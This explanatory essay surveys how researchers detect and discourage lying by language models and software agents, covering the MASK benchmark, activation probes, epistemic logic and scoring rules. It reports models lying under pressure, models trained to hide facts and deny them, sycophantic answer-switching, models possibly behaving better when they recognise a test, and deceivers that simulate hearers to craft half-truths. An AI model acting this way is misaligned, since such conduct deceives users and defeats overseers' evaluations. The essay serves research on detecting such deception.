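If a capable model's answer to a plain question is a good guide to its belief, researchers can compare that answer with what the model says when it has a reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with 1,500 examples, of which they kept 500 private. Each example is about a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

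1. A prompt written by a person puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times. If the answer is yes or no, two indirect questions check that the model is consistent.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares them.

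The model counts as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts the answer it consistently gives to neutral questions. Evasive replies don't count as lies, nor do answers on which the model has no consistent view. Comparing the neutral answer with the facts gives a separate accuracy score, so a model can be honest and wrong.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure: to misstate well-known facts, misstate facts given only in the prompt, stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a text that contains falsehoods, and write disinformation. An agent's report on dock 3 resembles the second kind, because the agent gets the dock's status from its input. The benchmark has no neutral questions for examples of the second kind and relies on the assumption that the model believes the facts in the prompt.

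Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (in 26.6% of examples), GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Grok 2 lied most often (63%). None of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, because many of the remaining replies were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60).

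The researchers checked the automatic scoring of 150 examples by hand and agreed with it 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of clear cases. This gives the method some support, but an insincere speaker can also answer the follow-up question insincerely, a problem that also arises in Habermas's account of sincerity.

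MASK doesn't test whether a model intends to deceive, which is part of the full definition of lying. Its prompts only make it plausible that a false statement would deceive someone, so the test is close to Caminada's simpler definition. MASK also doesn't cover half-truths and omissions. Its honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that refused to answer anything would score 100%.

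Another objection is that the neutral answer may not show what the model believed under pressure. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this about experiments in which researchers interrupt a guessing game and ask a model which secret it has chosen. The question changes the model's state, so the model may be choosing a secret only then, rather than reporting an earlier choice. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with different pieces of reasoning gives the objection some support, since the copy that answers neutrally has read a different text from the copy under pressure. The objection is strongest for uncertain judgements and weaker for the well-known facts in many MASK examples, on which copies rarely differ.

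### Honesty tests since MASK

Newer models still fail tests of this kind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports substantial dishonesty in an experiment with the MASK method, with about 83% yielding to pressure. Neither larger scale nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty.

Training can reduce lying. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), training models away from deceptive answers roughly halved their lies on MASK examples kept out of the training. One model trained with a variant of the method had low lie rates because it often failed to give a sensible answer. Under pressure, it never finished reasoning in 32% of its replies and answered a question nobody had asked in about 10%. A low lie rate is therefore an improvement only if the model still gives sensible answers.

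*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same comparison to flattery. The researchers ask a model a science question neutrally, then ask it again on behalf of a user who claims a doctorate from Berkeley and favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, they call it sycophantic lying. That label is doubtful, because an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that takes it seriously may have sincerely changed its mind. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer new evidence.

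A test for bullshit doesn't need to establish what a model believes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses 3,000 questions that a model has no good way to answer, such as those about events after its training or a value missing from a document. The model is in the same position as the dock monitor with a dead camera, and an honest model should say that it doesn't know. Among the 14 model versions analysed, those that declined to answer more often were not detectably better at judging their own confidence. The test can't detect a lie about something the model does know.

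Honesty scores on a test may not carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares 12 models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a game of social deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model, so their reluctance to lie didn't make them bad at lying. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding obviously fake names such as "ABC Company". Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses MASK prompts as typical examples of test-like input and contrasts them with real users' conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would look more honest than it is in ordinary use.

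### Reading belief from a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from these numbers whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. This should work even if the model lies convincingly. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), the researchers instructed one small model, Gemma 2 9B, to conceal answers it knew. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used only the model's output probabilities scored 0.99 at separating hesitant false answers from honest ones, but only 0.68 when the false answers were the most confident. A detector that used activations stayed near 0.95.

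Lies that a model has learned in training are harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something. One set of models assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers compared these trained lies with lies that the same base models told in response to ordinary prompts. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest.

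| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning did better on the trained lies, at 0.82. But the researchers selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this method an advantage. It would also fail if a model's reasoning didn't reveal its intentions.

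Role-play raises the question of whether a model that says something false in character believes it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. They trained probes on plainly true and false statements, and scaled the scores so that the false ones averaged 0 and the true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play a character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time.

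Another kind of fine-tuning, which makes a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the resulting model defended false claims 56% of the time. So role-playing seems to change mainly what a model says, while some other training also changes what it treats as true. This counts against the excuse that models in MASK sincerely adopt the beliefs of their roles, though it doesn't show that they intend to deceive. Sturgeon and colleagues note that the probes may respond to something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

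Probes can also fail during role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant character says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. It tests whether probes can recover that belief while the model plays a character who contradicts it, and reports failures of existing detectors. The definition makes the assistant's view the standard for every other character, which is reasonable if *b* normally deals with the assistant.

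*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether models believe what a prompt presents as true, which matters for MASK because it supplies facts in the prompt. The researchers translated a model's intermediate activations into words and looked for signs of scepticism. An ordinary model still treated a false fact as false when its prompt presented it as true, while models that the researchers had trained to accept facts from the prompt treated it much like a true one. The experiment shows that putting a fact in the prompt does not guarantee that the model believes it, though an ordinary model may accept a dock report more readily than a false claim about history, because it has no background knowledge that contradicts "dock 3 is free".

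A probe may succeed without detecting beliefs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined a task in which models predict which of two conflicting facts will determine their answer. A simple classifier did as well or better using only context-free representations of the names involved, perhaps because these reflect how common the names are. The paper also argues that changing a model's behaviour by altering a representation doesn't show that the model has access to that representation. The proof about Moore's sentence assumes that agents are right about their own beliefs, and language models may not meet that condition.

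Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may help auditors who also have other evidence. Better detectors alone won't solve the problem, because testing one requires examples of real lies. To identify a lie, researchers must first establish what the model believes by some other means, so they can test detectors only on lies that are detectable in at least some setting.

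## How a hearer should take what it is told

Agent *b* usually has only the message, some idea of what *a* wants, and its existing beliefs about dock 3. It usually cannot inspect *a*'s activations and has no record of what *a* says when nothing is at stake. The simplest policy is to believe what it hears, as people mostly do in ordinary conversation. Lewis's theory of convention explains why that can be reasonable and when it stops being so.

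### Truthfulness and trust

Lewis began with signals between parties who want the same thing. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a sexton can see whether the redcoats are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and Paul Revere has to act on this. The sexton hangs no lantern, one or two in the belfry to tell Revere which. The code is arbitrary, since one lantern could just as well have meant "by sea" if both men read it that way. Each therefore has a reason to follow whatever code he expects the other to follow.

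Hearers can act on an ordinary assertion in different ways. On hearing that dock 3 is free, *b* may send a truck, finish refuelling first, or do nothing. In each case, though, the hearer comes to believe the message. In 1975 Lewis therefore widened his notion of convention to cover beliefs as well as actions, and proposed that a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Speakers are truthful if they try never to utter sentences that are false in the language, which amounts to sincerity. Hearers are trusting if they believe that what others utter is true. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008) explains that the convention holds because members of the group expect truthfulness and trust to continue, and this expectation gives them a good reason to keep to both.

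The speaker *a* and the hearer *b* have different kinds of reasons. If *b* believes what it hears, *a* has a practical reason to be truthful, because "the dock is free" is then the best sentence for informing *b* that the dock is free. If *a* says so only when it believes it, the message is evidence about the dock, which gives *b* a reason to believe it. Each reason depends on what the other agent does, so both can be lost. If half the monitors in the yard reported at random, dispatchers would stop listening, and the other monitors would then gain nothing by taking care.

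Whether the speaker is truthful depends on what Lewis calls an interest in communication. If *a* wants dock 3 for its own truck, it has no such interest on this occasion, and its lie works because *b* trusts it. Amadae treats this dependence on interests as the main difference between Lewis and the game theorists on one side and Searle, Habermas and the philosopher Paul Grice on the other. For the first group, truthful signalling follows from aligned interests, and speakers deceive when their motives are mixed and they calculate that false information will benefit them.

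Two other objections concern the convention itself. *Language Use Without Conventions* argues that Lewis requires too much common knowledge. If enough French speakers thought their language was innate, they would not count as parties to a convention on his account, yet they would still be speaking French. The same goes for software that ships with a fixed vocabulary and does not represent any alternatives. Schwarz, in *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, finds the trust condition mostly redundant, because anyone who takes part in a convention of truthfulness already expects others to say "it's raining" only when they believe it. The trust condition adds only the confidence that the speaker's beliefs are reliable. *b* needs that confidence to go from believing that *a* thinks the dock is free to sending a truck there.

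### Three speakers and three hearers

Lewis describes what hearers ordinarily do, but for a program someone has to specify the update exactly. Van Ditmarsch specifies it in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, using a logic in which an announcement turns one set of possible worlds into another. He ignores the speaker's intentions and considers only what the speaker believes at the time. An announcement of *p* is truthful if the speaker *a* believes *p* ($B_a\,p$), a lie if *a* believes *p* is false ($B_a \neg p$), and a bluff (Sakama and colleagues' bullshit) if *a* believes neither.

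A credulous hearer can't tell these apart and treats them all as truthful. The hearer *b* rules out every world in which *a* does not believe *p*, while *a*'s own view of the dock does not change.

Suppose that *a* knows whether dock 3 is free and *b* doesn't. Two worlds are enough to represent this. In the diagram, an arrow labelled *b* runs from one world to another that *b* considers possible in the first. A circular arrow means that the agent considers the world it is in possible. The underline marks the actual world, where the dock is occupied. The double arrow in the middle represents *a*'s lie that the dock is free.

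$$\overset{a,\,b\;\circlearrowleft}{\underline{\text{occupied}}}\;\overset{b}{\longleftrightarrow}\;\overset{a,\,b\;\circlearrowleft}{\text{free}}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\overset{a\;\circlearrowleft}{\underline{\text{occupied}}}\;\overset{b}{\longrightarrow}\;\overset{a,\,b\;\circlearrowleft}{\text{free}}$$

On the right, *b*'s only arrow from the actual world leads to "free". So *b* believes that the dock is free and that *a* believes it too, while *a* still believes the dock is occupied. This works only if the speaker appears in the model. Simpler logics of public announcement have only an anonymous source. Representing *a*'s lie there as a false announcement that *a* believes *p* would remove *a*'s circular arrow too, and *a* would come to believe its own lie.

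Suppose *b* had already seen a truck in the dock and believed the dock was occupied. Van Ditmarsch considers three ways a hearer can handle a report that contradicts its beliefs.

| Hearer | What *b* does with "dock 3 is free" | What *b* believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accepts it on top of its old belief | Everything, because no world is left that *b* considers possible |
| Sceptical | Rejects it | The dock is occupied |
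| Belief-revising | Accepts it and gives up whatever conflicts with it | The dock is free |

The credulous hearer is worst off, because it now believes both that the dock is free and that it is occupied, and therefore believes every other proposition as well. The sceptic keeps its view of the dock but may still learn something about *a*. A charitable sceptic concludes that *a* sincerely believes the dock is free but is mistaken.

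The belief-revising hearer needs a richer model, in which it ranks worlds by plausibility and believes what holds in the most plausible ones. A report reorders the worlds without deleting any, so a later photograph can bring the world with an occupied dock back to the top. Van Ditmarsch has the hearer treat truthfulness as the most plausible explanation of a message, bluffing as the next and lying as the last, which he thinks is about as charitable as a hearer can be.

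None of these policies is good enough for a yard with several monitors. If one monitor reports "free" and the next reports "occupied", a sceptic that started with no opinion believes the first and a belief-reviser believes the second. The outcome depends on the order of the reports, which has nothing to do with which report is correct. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges that his agents believe a lie completely or not at all, and that the logic cannot make a hearer more confident after repeated reports or warier after it has caught a lie.

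### Lies that become true

Some lies become true by changing the hearer's beliefs. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with an old riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered whole number, zero or higher, and both know that their numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

1. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number, which could be 1 or 3. This tells Bill that she doesn't have 0, because with 0 she would have known that he had 1.
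2. Bill says that he knows her number. This is a lie, since she could have 2 or 4.
3. Anne believes him. Only with a 1 could Bill have worked out her number from her first remark, so she concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. She is sincere and wrong.
4. Bill now works out that she has 2. With 4, she would have thought he had 3 or 5, and in neither case could he have known her number, so she would not have believed him.

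Bill's claim to know Anne's number was false when he made it, and her mistaken reply has made it true.

Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, study such cases in general. They leave the speaker out and call any false announcement a lie. Writing $[\varphi]\psi$ for "after the announcement of $\varphi$, $\psi$ holds", they call $\varphi$ a true lie if it always satisfies

$$\neg\varphi \rightarrow [\varphi]\varphi.$$

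Some sentences become true when the hearer accepts them, but only in the right circumstances. Suppose dock 3 is free but *b* isn't sure of it, and *a* says, "Dock 3 is free and you believe it is." The sentence is false at first because *b* doesn't believe it yet, and becomes true once *b* accepts it. If the dock had been occupied, the sentence would have stayed false even after *b* accepted it.

The message "Either dock 3 is free or you believe it is" is false only if the dock is occupied and *b* doesn't believe it is free. If *b* accepts the message in that case, it concludes that the dock is free, because it is aware of its own beliefs and can rule out the second half. The message is then true, but only because *b* now has a false belief about the dock. A rule that only checked whether messages were true after delivery would allow it.

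A lie can also change the facts by changing what people do. Ågotnes and colleagues describe two friends who are unsure whether to go to a party. Someone tells each of them that the other is going, so both go. In the yard, a manager could tell the crane that the truck is on its way to dock 3, and tell the truck that the crane is. If both believe it and set off, both messages come true and the unloading gets done. If only one believes it, that one waits at the dock alone.

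### Putting a probability on the speaker

A hearer with degrees of belief can believe a report to some degree instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose *a* tells *b* that dock 3 is free. Before the report, *b* thought the dock was as likely to be free as occupied, and that *a* was informed and sincere with probability 0.8. Otherwise *a* is stuck, and says "free" whether or not the dock is free, perhaps because its camera has frozen or because its owner earns a fee per truck. Whether *a* is stuck doesn't depend on the state of the dock.

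| Dock 3 | Agent *a* | Before the message | What *a* would say | After hearing "free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | informed and sincere | 0.4 | "free" | 0.67 |
| occupied | informed and sincere | 0.4 | "occupied" | 0 |
| free | stuck | 0.1 | "free" | 0.17 |
| occupied | stuck | 0.1 | "free" | 0.17 |

The message eliminates the second row and leaves a total of 0.6. Dividing the other rows by 0.6 gives

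$$P(\text{dock free}\mid\text{message})=\frac{0.4+0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.83,\qquad P(a\text{ sincere}\mid\text{message})=\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.67.$$

So *b* becomes more confident that the dock is free and less confident in *a*. The first change is expected, because *a* always reports "free" when the dock is free, but when the dock is occupied it does so only if it is stuck, which happens one time in five. The report therefore multiplies the odds of a free dock by five.

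Hearing "free" lowers *b*'s trust in *a*, even though *a* has said nothing suspicious, because a stuck speaker says "free" every time and a sincere one only half the time. This halves the odds that *a* is sincere, from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1. If *a* had said "occupied", *b* would have become certain that the dock was occupied and that *a* was sincere, because a stuck speaker never says "occupied".

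*b*'s trust in *a* then depends on whether *b* can check the report. If the truck arrives and the dock is free, trust goes back to 0.8 and no higher, because both kinds of speaker would have said "free" about a free dock. If the dock is occupied, trust drops to zero. If *b* never finds out, and *a* reports "free" again on the next two days, the odds that *a* is trustworthy halve each time. With a fresh 50% prior each day, the three reports take *b*'s belief in a free dock to 83%, 75% and 67%. Repeating the message on the same day has no effect, since both kinds of speaker would repeat it.

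Whether a report raises or lowers *b*'s trust depends on how *b* thinks a bad speaker behaves. If *a* might want dock 3 for itself, its typical lie is "occupied", so "occupied" is the report that should lower *b*'s trust. A hearer therefore needs some idea of what the speaker wants and how often speakers go wrong.

### When cheap talk informs

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it or hold the sender to it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and hearer want slightly different things and both know it.

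Suppose dock 3 will come free at some moment in the next hour, with every moment equally likely. Agent *a* knows exactly when, and *b* has to decide when its truck should arrive. Agent *b* would like the truck to arrive the moment the dock comes free. Agent *a* wants to sweep the bay first, so it would like the truck three minutes later. This difference, 1/20 of the hour, is *a*'s bias. Each agent's loss is the square of the gap between the arrival time and its own ideal, so a gap of six minutes is four times as bad as one of three.

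An exact report can't survive here. If *b* took *a*'s number at face value, *a* would add three minutes to it. If *b* learned to subtract three, *a* would add six. But *a* can credibly send one of three vague messages:

| Message | When the dock comes free | When *b* has the truck arrive |
|---|---|---|
| "soon" | 0 to 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| "in a while" | 8 to 28 minutes | 18 minutes |
| "later" | 28 to 60 minutes | 44 minutes |

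When *b* receives a message, it does best to aim for the middle of the interval. The cuts, at 8 and 28 minutes (2/15 and 7/15 of the hour), have to fall where *a* is indifferent between two messages. If the dock comes free at 8 minutes, *a* would like the truck at 11, and the midpoints on either side of the cut, 4 and 18, are both seven minutes away. If it comes free at 28 minutes, *a* would like the truck at 31, and the midpoints 18 and 44 are both thirteen minutes away. At any other time, *a* strictly prefers the message that fits the facts, so it has no reason to lie.

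The intervals get longer because *a* is always tempted to exaggerate upwards, and a vaguer message at the top makes that less attractive. Each interval must exceed the one before it by four times the bias, here 12 minutes. With three intervals the lengths are 8, 20 and 32, which add up to 60. Four intervals would need 12 + 24 + 36 = 72 minutes for the extra lengths alone, so three is the most that this bias allows. In general, with a bias *d* measured as a fraction of the whole range, *N* messages are possible only if

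$$2N(N-1)\,d < 1.$$

As the bias *d* shrinks, *a* can report more precisely. If *d* is a quarter of an hour or more, *a* cannot credibly distinguish even two cases, so the hearer learns nothing from what *a* says.

With the three messages, *b*'s typical error (root mean square) falls from about 17 minutes to under 8. So a speaker with mixed motives can be honest but imprecise, a case that the contrast between aligned interests and mixed motives leaves out. The babbling that Heath predicted isn't inevitable when the conflict is small enough, but it is still possible, because *a* has no reason to choose its words with care if *b* ignores every message.

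Both agents would be better off if *a* could bind itself to exact reports. Then *b* would make no error, and the truck would always come three minutes earlier than *a* would like. With vague messages, it typically misses *a*'s preferred time by over eight minutes. So *a*'s temptation to shade the truth hurts *a*, even though *b* sees through it. A yard that wanted more precise reports from *a* would do well to schedule time for sweeping, since that would remove the bias.

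### A speaker that simulates the hearer

Crawford and Sobel's agents work out each other's behaviour perfectly, but the deceiver in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) has to guess what the hearer believes. It uses these guesses to simulate the hearer receiving each possible answer, and looks for one that leads the hearer to the false conclusion it wants. If *a* knows that *b* believes "if the truck has left, the dock is free", the simulation will show that telling *b* the truck has left is enough to make *b* conclude that the dock is free. The method can therefore find half-truths as well as lies.

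Before speaking, the deceiver estimates its chance of success by multiplying its estimate of the hearer's trust, which depends on its skill at reading the hearer, by its confidence in its model of the hearer's mind. A reckless deceiver goes ahead if the product is at least 0.25, and a cautious one requires 0.75. A credulous hearer believes a speaker if its trust in that speaker is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one requires 0.75.

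For example, suppose *a* estimates *b*'s trust at 0.8 and its own confidence in its model of *b* at 0.6. The product is 0.48, which is high enough for a reckless *a* to try the deception but not for a cautious one. If *b*'s trust is actually 0.5, the attempt works if *b* is credulous and fails if *b* is sceptical. A hearer that is hard to read gets some protection even without detecting deception, because a cautious *a* that is unsure what *b* knows will be honest.

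Sarkadi and colleagues deliberately do not specify how agents should calculate trust, skill and confidence, and they choose the thresholds by hand. A designer could instead derive *b*'s threshold from its payoffs, since the risk of a wasted trip and the risk of a collision require different amounts of trust.

Their rule that a hearer with low trust believes the opposite of what it hears is harder to defend. In the example with the stuck speaker this would be a mistake, because even if *b* were certain that *a* was stuck, hearing "free" would leave the probability that the dock is free at 50%. Believing the opposite makes sense only if the speaker says "free" more often when the dock is occupied than when it is free. The rule would also let *a* mislead *b* by telling the truth, if *a* knew that *b* would reverse its message.

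### People lying about marbles

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, studied whether people reason about each other in this way. They focused on the content of the lie, which is often all that a software agent has to go on. Much of the earlier research on catching lies had looked at facial expressions, pauses and similar cues, and found that people do little better than chance.

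In their game, two players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten, counts the red ones, and reports either that number or a false one. The receiver accepts the report or rejects it as a lie. In one version, the sender earns a point for each red marble reported and the receiver earns a point for each blue one, so the sender wants to report a high number. If the receiver catches a lie, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, both get their usual points, but the receiver also loses 5.

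Because players had to win by as many points as possible, the scoring determines how suspicious a receiver should be. If the sender reports seven red marbles, accepting the report leaves the receiver 4 points behind for the round, whether or not it is true. Rejecting it puts the receiver 10 ahead if it is a lie and 9 behind if it is true. Rejecting is therefore better if the probability of a lie is above 5/19, or about 26%. The threshold is 20% for a report of ten and 56% for a report of two, so a receiver should need less evidence to reject the reports that favour the sender most.

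How likely a report is to be a lie depends on the share of red marbles in the box. A draw with seven or more reds comes up less than once in a thousand rounds if 20% of the marbles are red, but in 88% of rounds if 80% are. Reporting such a draw would be an obvious lie in the first case and unremarkable in the second, so a sender who anticipates this should tell smaller lies when red marbles are rare. Oey and colleagues built a model in which each player reasons about the other in this way, and compared it with simpler accounts. In one, people merely dislike telling big lies, so they should add a little to the truth whatever is in the box. In another, they think receivers accuse at random, so they should always tell the biggest lie available.

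The first experiment had 212 participants after exclusions, each of whom played 100 rounds and alternated between the two roles. The box held 20%, 50% or 80% red marbles, and the sender earned points for red in some games and for blue in others. Each extra red marble in the true draw cut the odds of a lie by about a quarter when red earned points (a slope of −0.28 in log-odds) and raised them by about 16% when blue did (+0.15). People lied more when the truth was worse for them, which a dislike of big lies alone doesn't predict.

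Senders also adjusted the size of their lies to the contents of the box, and receivers adjusted which reports they rejected. In a second experiment, senders fitted their lies to what their audience believed, even when their own beliefs differed. This is the stronger evidence that they were thinking about the hearer, because senders who considered only their own beliefs would have told different lies.

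Participants thought they were playing another person but were playing a computer. They saw only the running scores, and only every fifth round, so they had little chance to learn an opponent's habits. Oey and colleagues also counted every false report as a lie, including accidental ones. Lying was part of the game, so nobody risked being thought dishonest after it ended.

### Language models as hearers

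Language models have trouble even with speakers who aren't trying to deceive them. In the debates that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield ran, models gave up correct answers after reading other models' faulty reasoning. They behaved like hearers that revise their beliefs to fit the latest message, when they should have compared its sender's reliability with their own.

Judging whether another model is lying is harder. The language-model judge in Cooney and colleagues' tests reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, but it could read the speaker's written reasoning, while *b* normally sees only the message.

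Even at that accuracy, *b* would get many false alarms. Suppose 5% of the reports in the yard are lies, and a judge catches 82% of the lies and clears 82% of the honest reports. Out of 1,000 reports, it flags 41 of the 50 lies and 171 of the 950 honest ones, so about four in five of the flagged reports are honest. It would make sense for *b* to check dock 3 through a second camera after a flag, but not to dismiss *a* as a liar.

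## Rewarding truthful reports that nobody can check

A yard manager can use payments to encourage honest reports without seeing the dock or knowing which monitors are lying. Economists have designed payments under which an agent expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes. Developers can use the same formulas as training rewards for software.

### When the facts come out later

The easiest case is a forecast that the manager can check. Suppose *a* thinks dock 3 is 70% likely to be free at noon, and the manager will see at noon whether it is. If the manager paid *a* the probability it gave to what happened, a report of 70% would earn 0.7 if the dock was free and 0.3 if it was occupied, but *a* would do best to report 100%.

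A scoring rule is strictly proper if an agent maximises its expected score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns. The two best-known examples are the quadratic and logarithmic rules. If *a* reported probability *r* for the outcome that occurred, the quadratic rule gives a score of $2r - r^2 - (1-r)^2$ and the logarithmic rule gives $\ln r$. The table shows *a*'s expected score for four possible reports.

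| Reported chance that the dock is free | Simple payment | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | **0.58** | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| 100% | **0.70** | 0.40 | −∞ |

Under the logarithmic rule, an agent that believes an event has probability *q* and reports *r* expects a score of $q\ln r + (1-q)\ln(1-r)$. Its slope with respect to *r* is $q/r - (1-q)/(1-r)$, which is zero only when $r = q$.

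The negative scores don't matter, because the manager can add a constant to every payment or multiply them all by a positive number without changing which report is best. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use the multiplier to motivate an agent to look carefully, or to outweigh a bribe of known size. They advise against the logarithmic rule when some outcomes are very unlikely, because its penalties have no limit.

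Proper scoring rules assume that agents maximise their expected score. A person who dislikes risk would move a report of 70% towards 50%, where the payment is the same either way. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) shows how to correct for people's attitudes to risk. A designer who writes the agent can avoid the problem by making it maximise its expected score.

### Scoring one report against another

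The manager often never learns the answer. By the time anyone reaches dock 3, a truck may have come or gone. The manager could pay two monitors whenever their reports match, but this rewards each monitor for guessing what the other will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a game in which two players score by typing the same label for a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know which kind it is.

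Miller and colleagues proposed a different method, called peer prediction. The manager uses *a*'s report to forecast what another monitor, *c*, will report, and pays *a* according to how accurate the forecast is.

Their numerical example also applies to a foggy yard. Suppose dock 3 is free half the time. Each monitor has its own camera, which shows "free" 85% of the time when the dock is free and 45% of the time when it is occupied. If *a*'s camera shows "free", the chance that *c*'s does too is 71%. If *a*'s camera shows "occupied", the chance that *c*'s shows "free" is still 54%. So if the manager paid for matching reports, *a* would say "free" whatever it saw.

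Under peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, *a*'s expected scores are as follows, provided *c* is honest.

| What *a* sees | *a* says "free" | *a* says "occupied" |
|---|---|---|
| free | **−0.60** | −0.66 |
| occupied | −0.75 | **−0.69** |

For example, if *a* sees "occupied" but says "free", the manager forecasts a 71% chance that *c* says "free", but *a* knows the chance is 54%. The expected score is therefore $0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$. Honesty has a higher expected score whatever *a* sees, and the same is true for *c* if *a* is honest. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither monitor gains by changing its behaviour alone. Neither has to do the calculation if it trusts the manager to do it.

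There are other equilibria, however. Suppose *c* always says "free" without looking. Then *a* scores $\ln 0.71 \approx -0.34$ for saying "free" and $\ln 0.54 \approx -0.62$ for saying "occupied", so it should always say "free" too. Both monitors then score −0.34 without looking, which is higher than the honest monitors' average of −0.63. Always saying "occupied" is also an equilibrium, with a lower score of −0.78.

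Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each monitor's partner at random after the reports are in, and charging each monitor's payment to another monitor so that the group as a whole can't profit. Both measures discourage collusion, but it is still an equilibrium for every monitor to always report "free". In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck adjust the scoring rule so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other, though the manager still has to know how often the cameras err.

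### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec removed that requirement with a method he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each agent answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share that gives answer *k*, $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, and $y_k$ the agent's own prediction. An agent that answers *k* scores

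$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

The first term is positive if the answer is "surprisingly common", meaning that more agents gave it than the group predicted. The second term scores the agent's prediction and reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right.

Suppose hundreds of monitors have the same kind of foggy camera and dock 3 is occupied. On average, 55% of them see "occupied". The monitors that see "occupied" predict that 46% of the group will report it, while those that see "free" predict 29%. The geometric mean of all their predictions is about 37.5%, so "occupied" is surprisingly common and scores $\ln(0.55/0.375) \approx 0.38$. "Free" is less common than predicted and scores $-0.30$.

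Each monitor treats what it sees as evidence that others see the same. Monitors that see something else lack this evidence, so it expects them to underestimate how common its observation is. It therefore expects its truthful answer to be surprisingly common. On the first term, a monitor that sees "occupied" expects to gain 0.15 by reporting it and to lose 0.19 by reporting "free". One that sees "free" expects to gain 0.04 by telling the truth and to lose 0.34 by lying.

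The argument requires a large group of Bayesian agents with a common prior, in which each agent's view is evidence about the others' views. It also requires each agent to expect the others to be honest.

### Experiments with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a version of peer prediction on 1,988 online workers. In the experiment's story, children visit one of two houses, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays according to what the children claim. The workers played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds and could see summaries of each other's earlier claims.

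Under one payment rule, players averaged $0.91 a round if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. By the end, players had settled on M&M's in 46% of the games and on honesty in about 5%. Under another rule, players received $0.15 each if they all made the same claim and averaged $0.50 if everyone was honest. Few groups became unanimous, but none settled on honesty. When players instead received a flat $0.90 and played alone, two-thirds were honest in every round.

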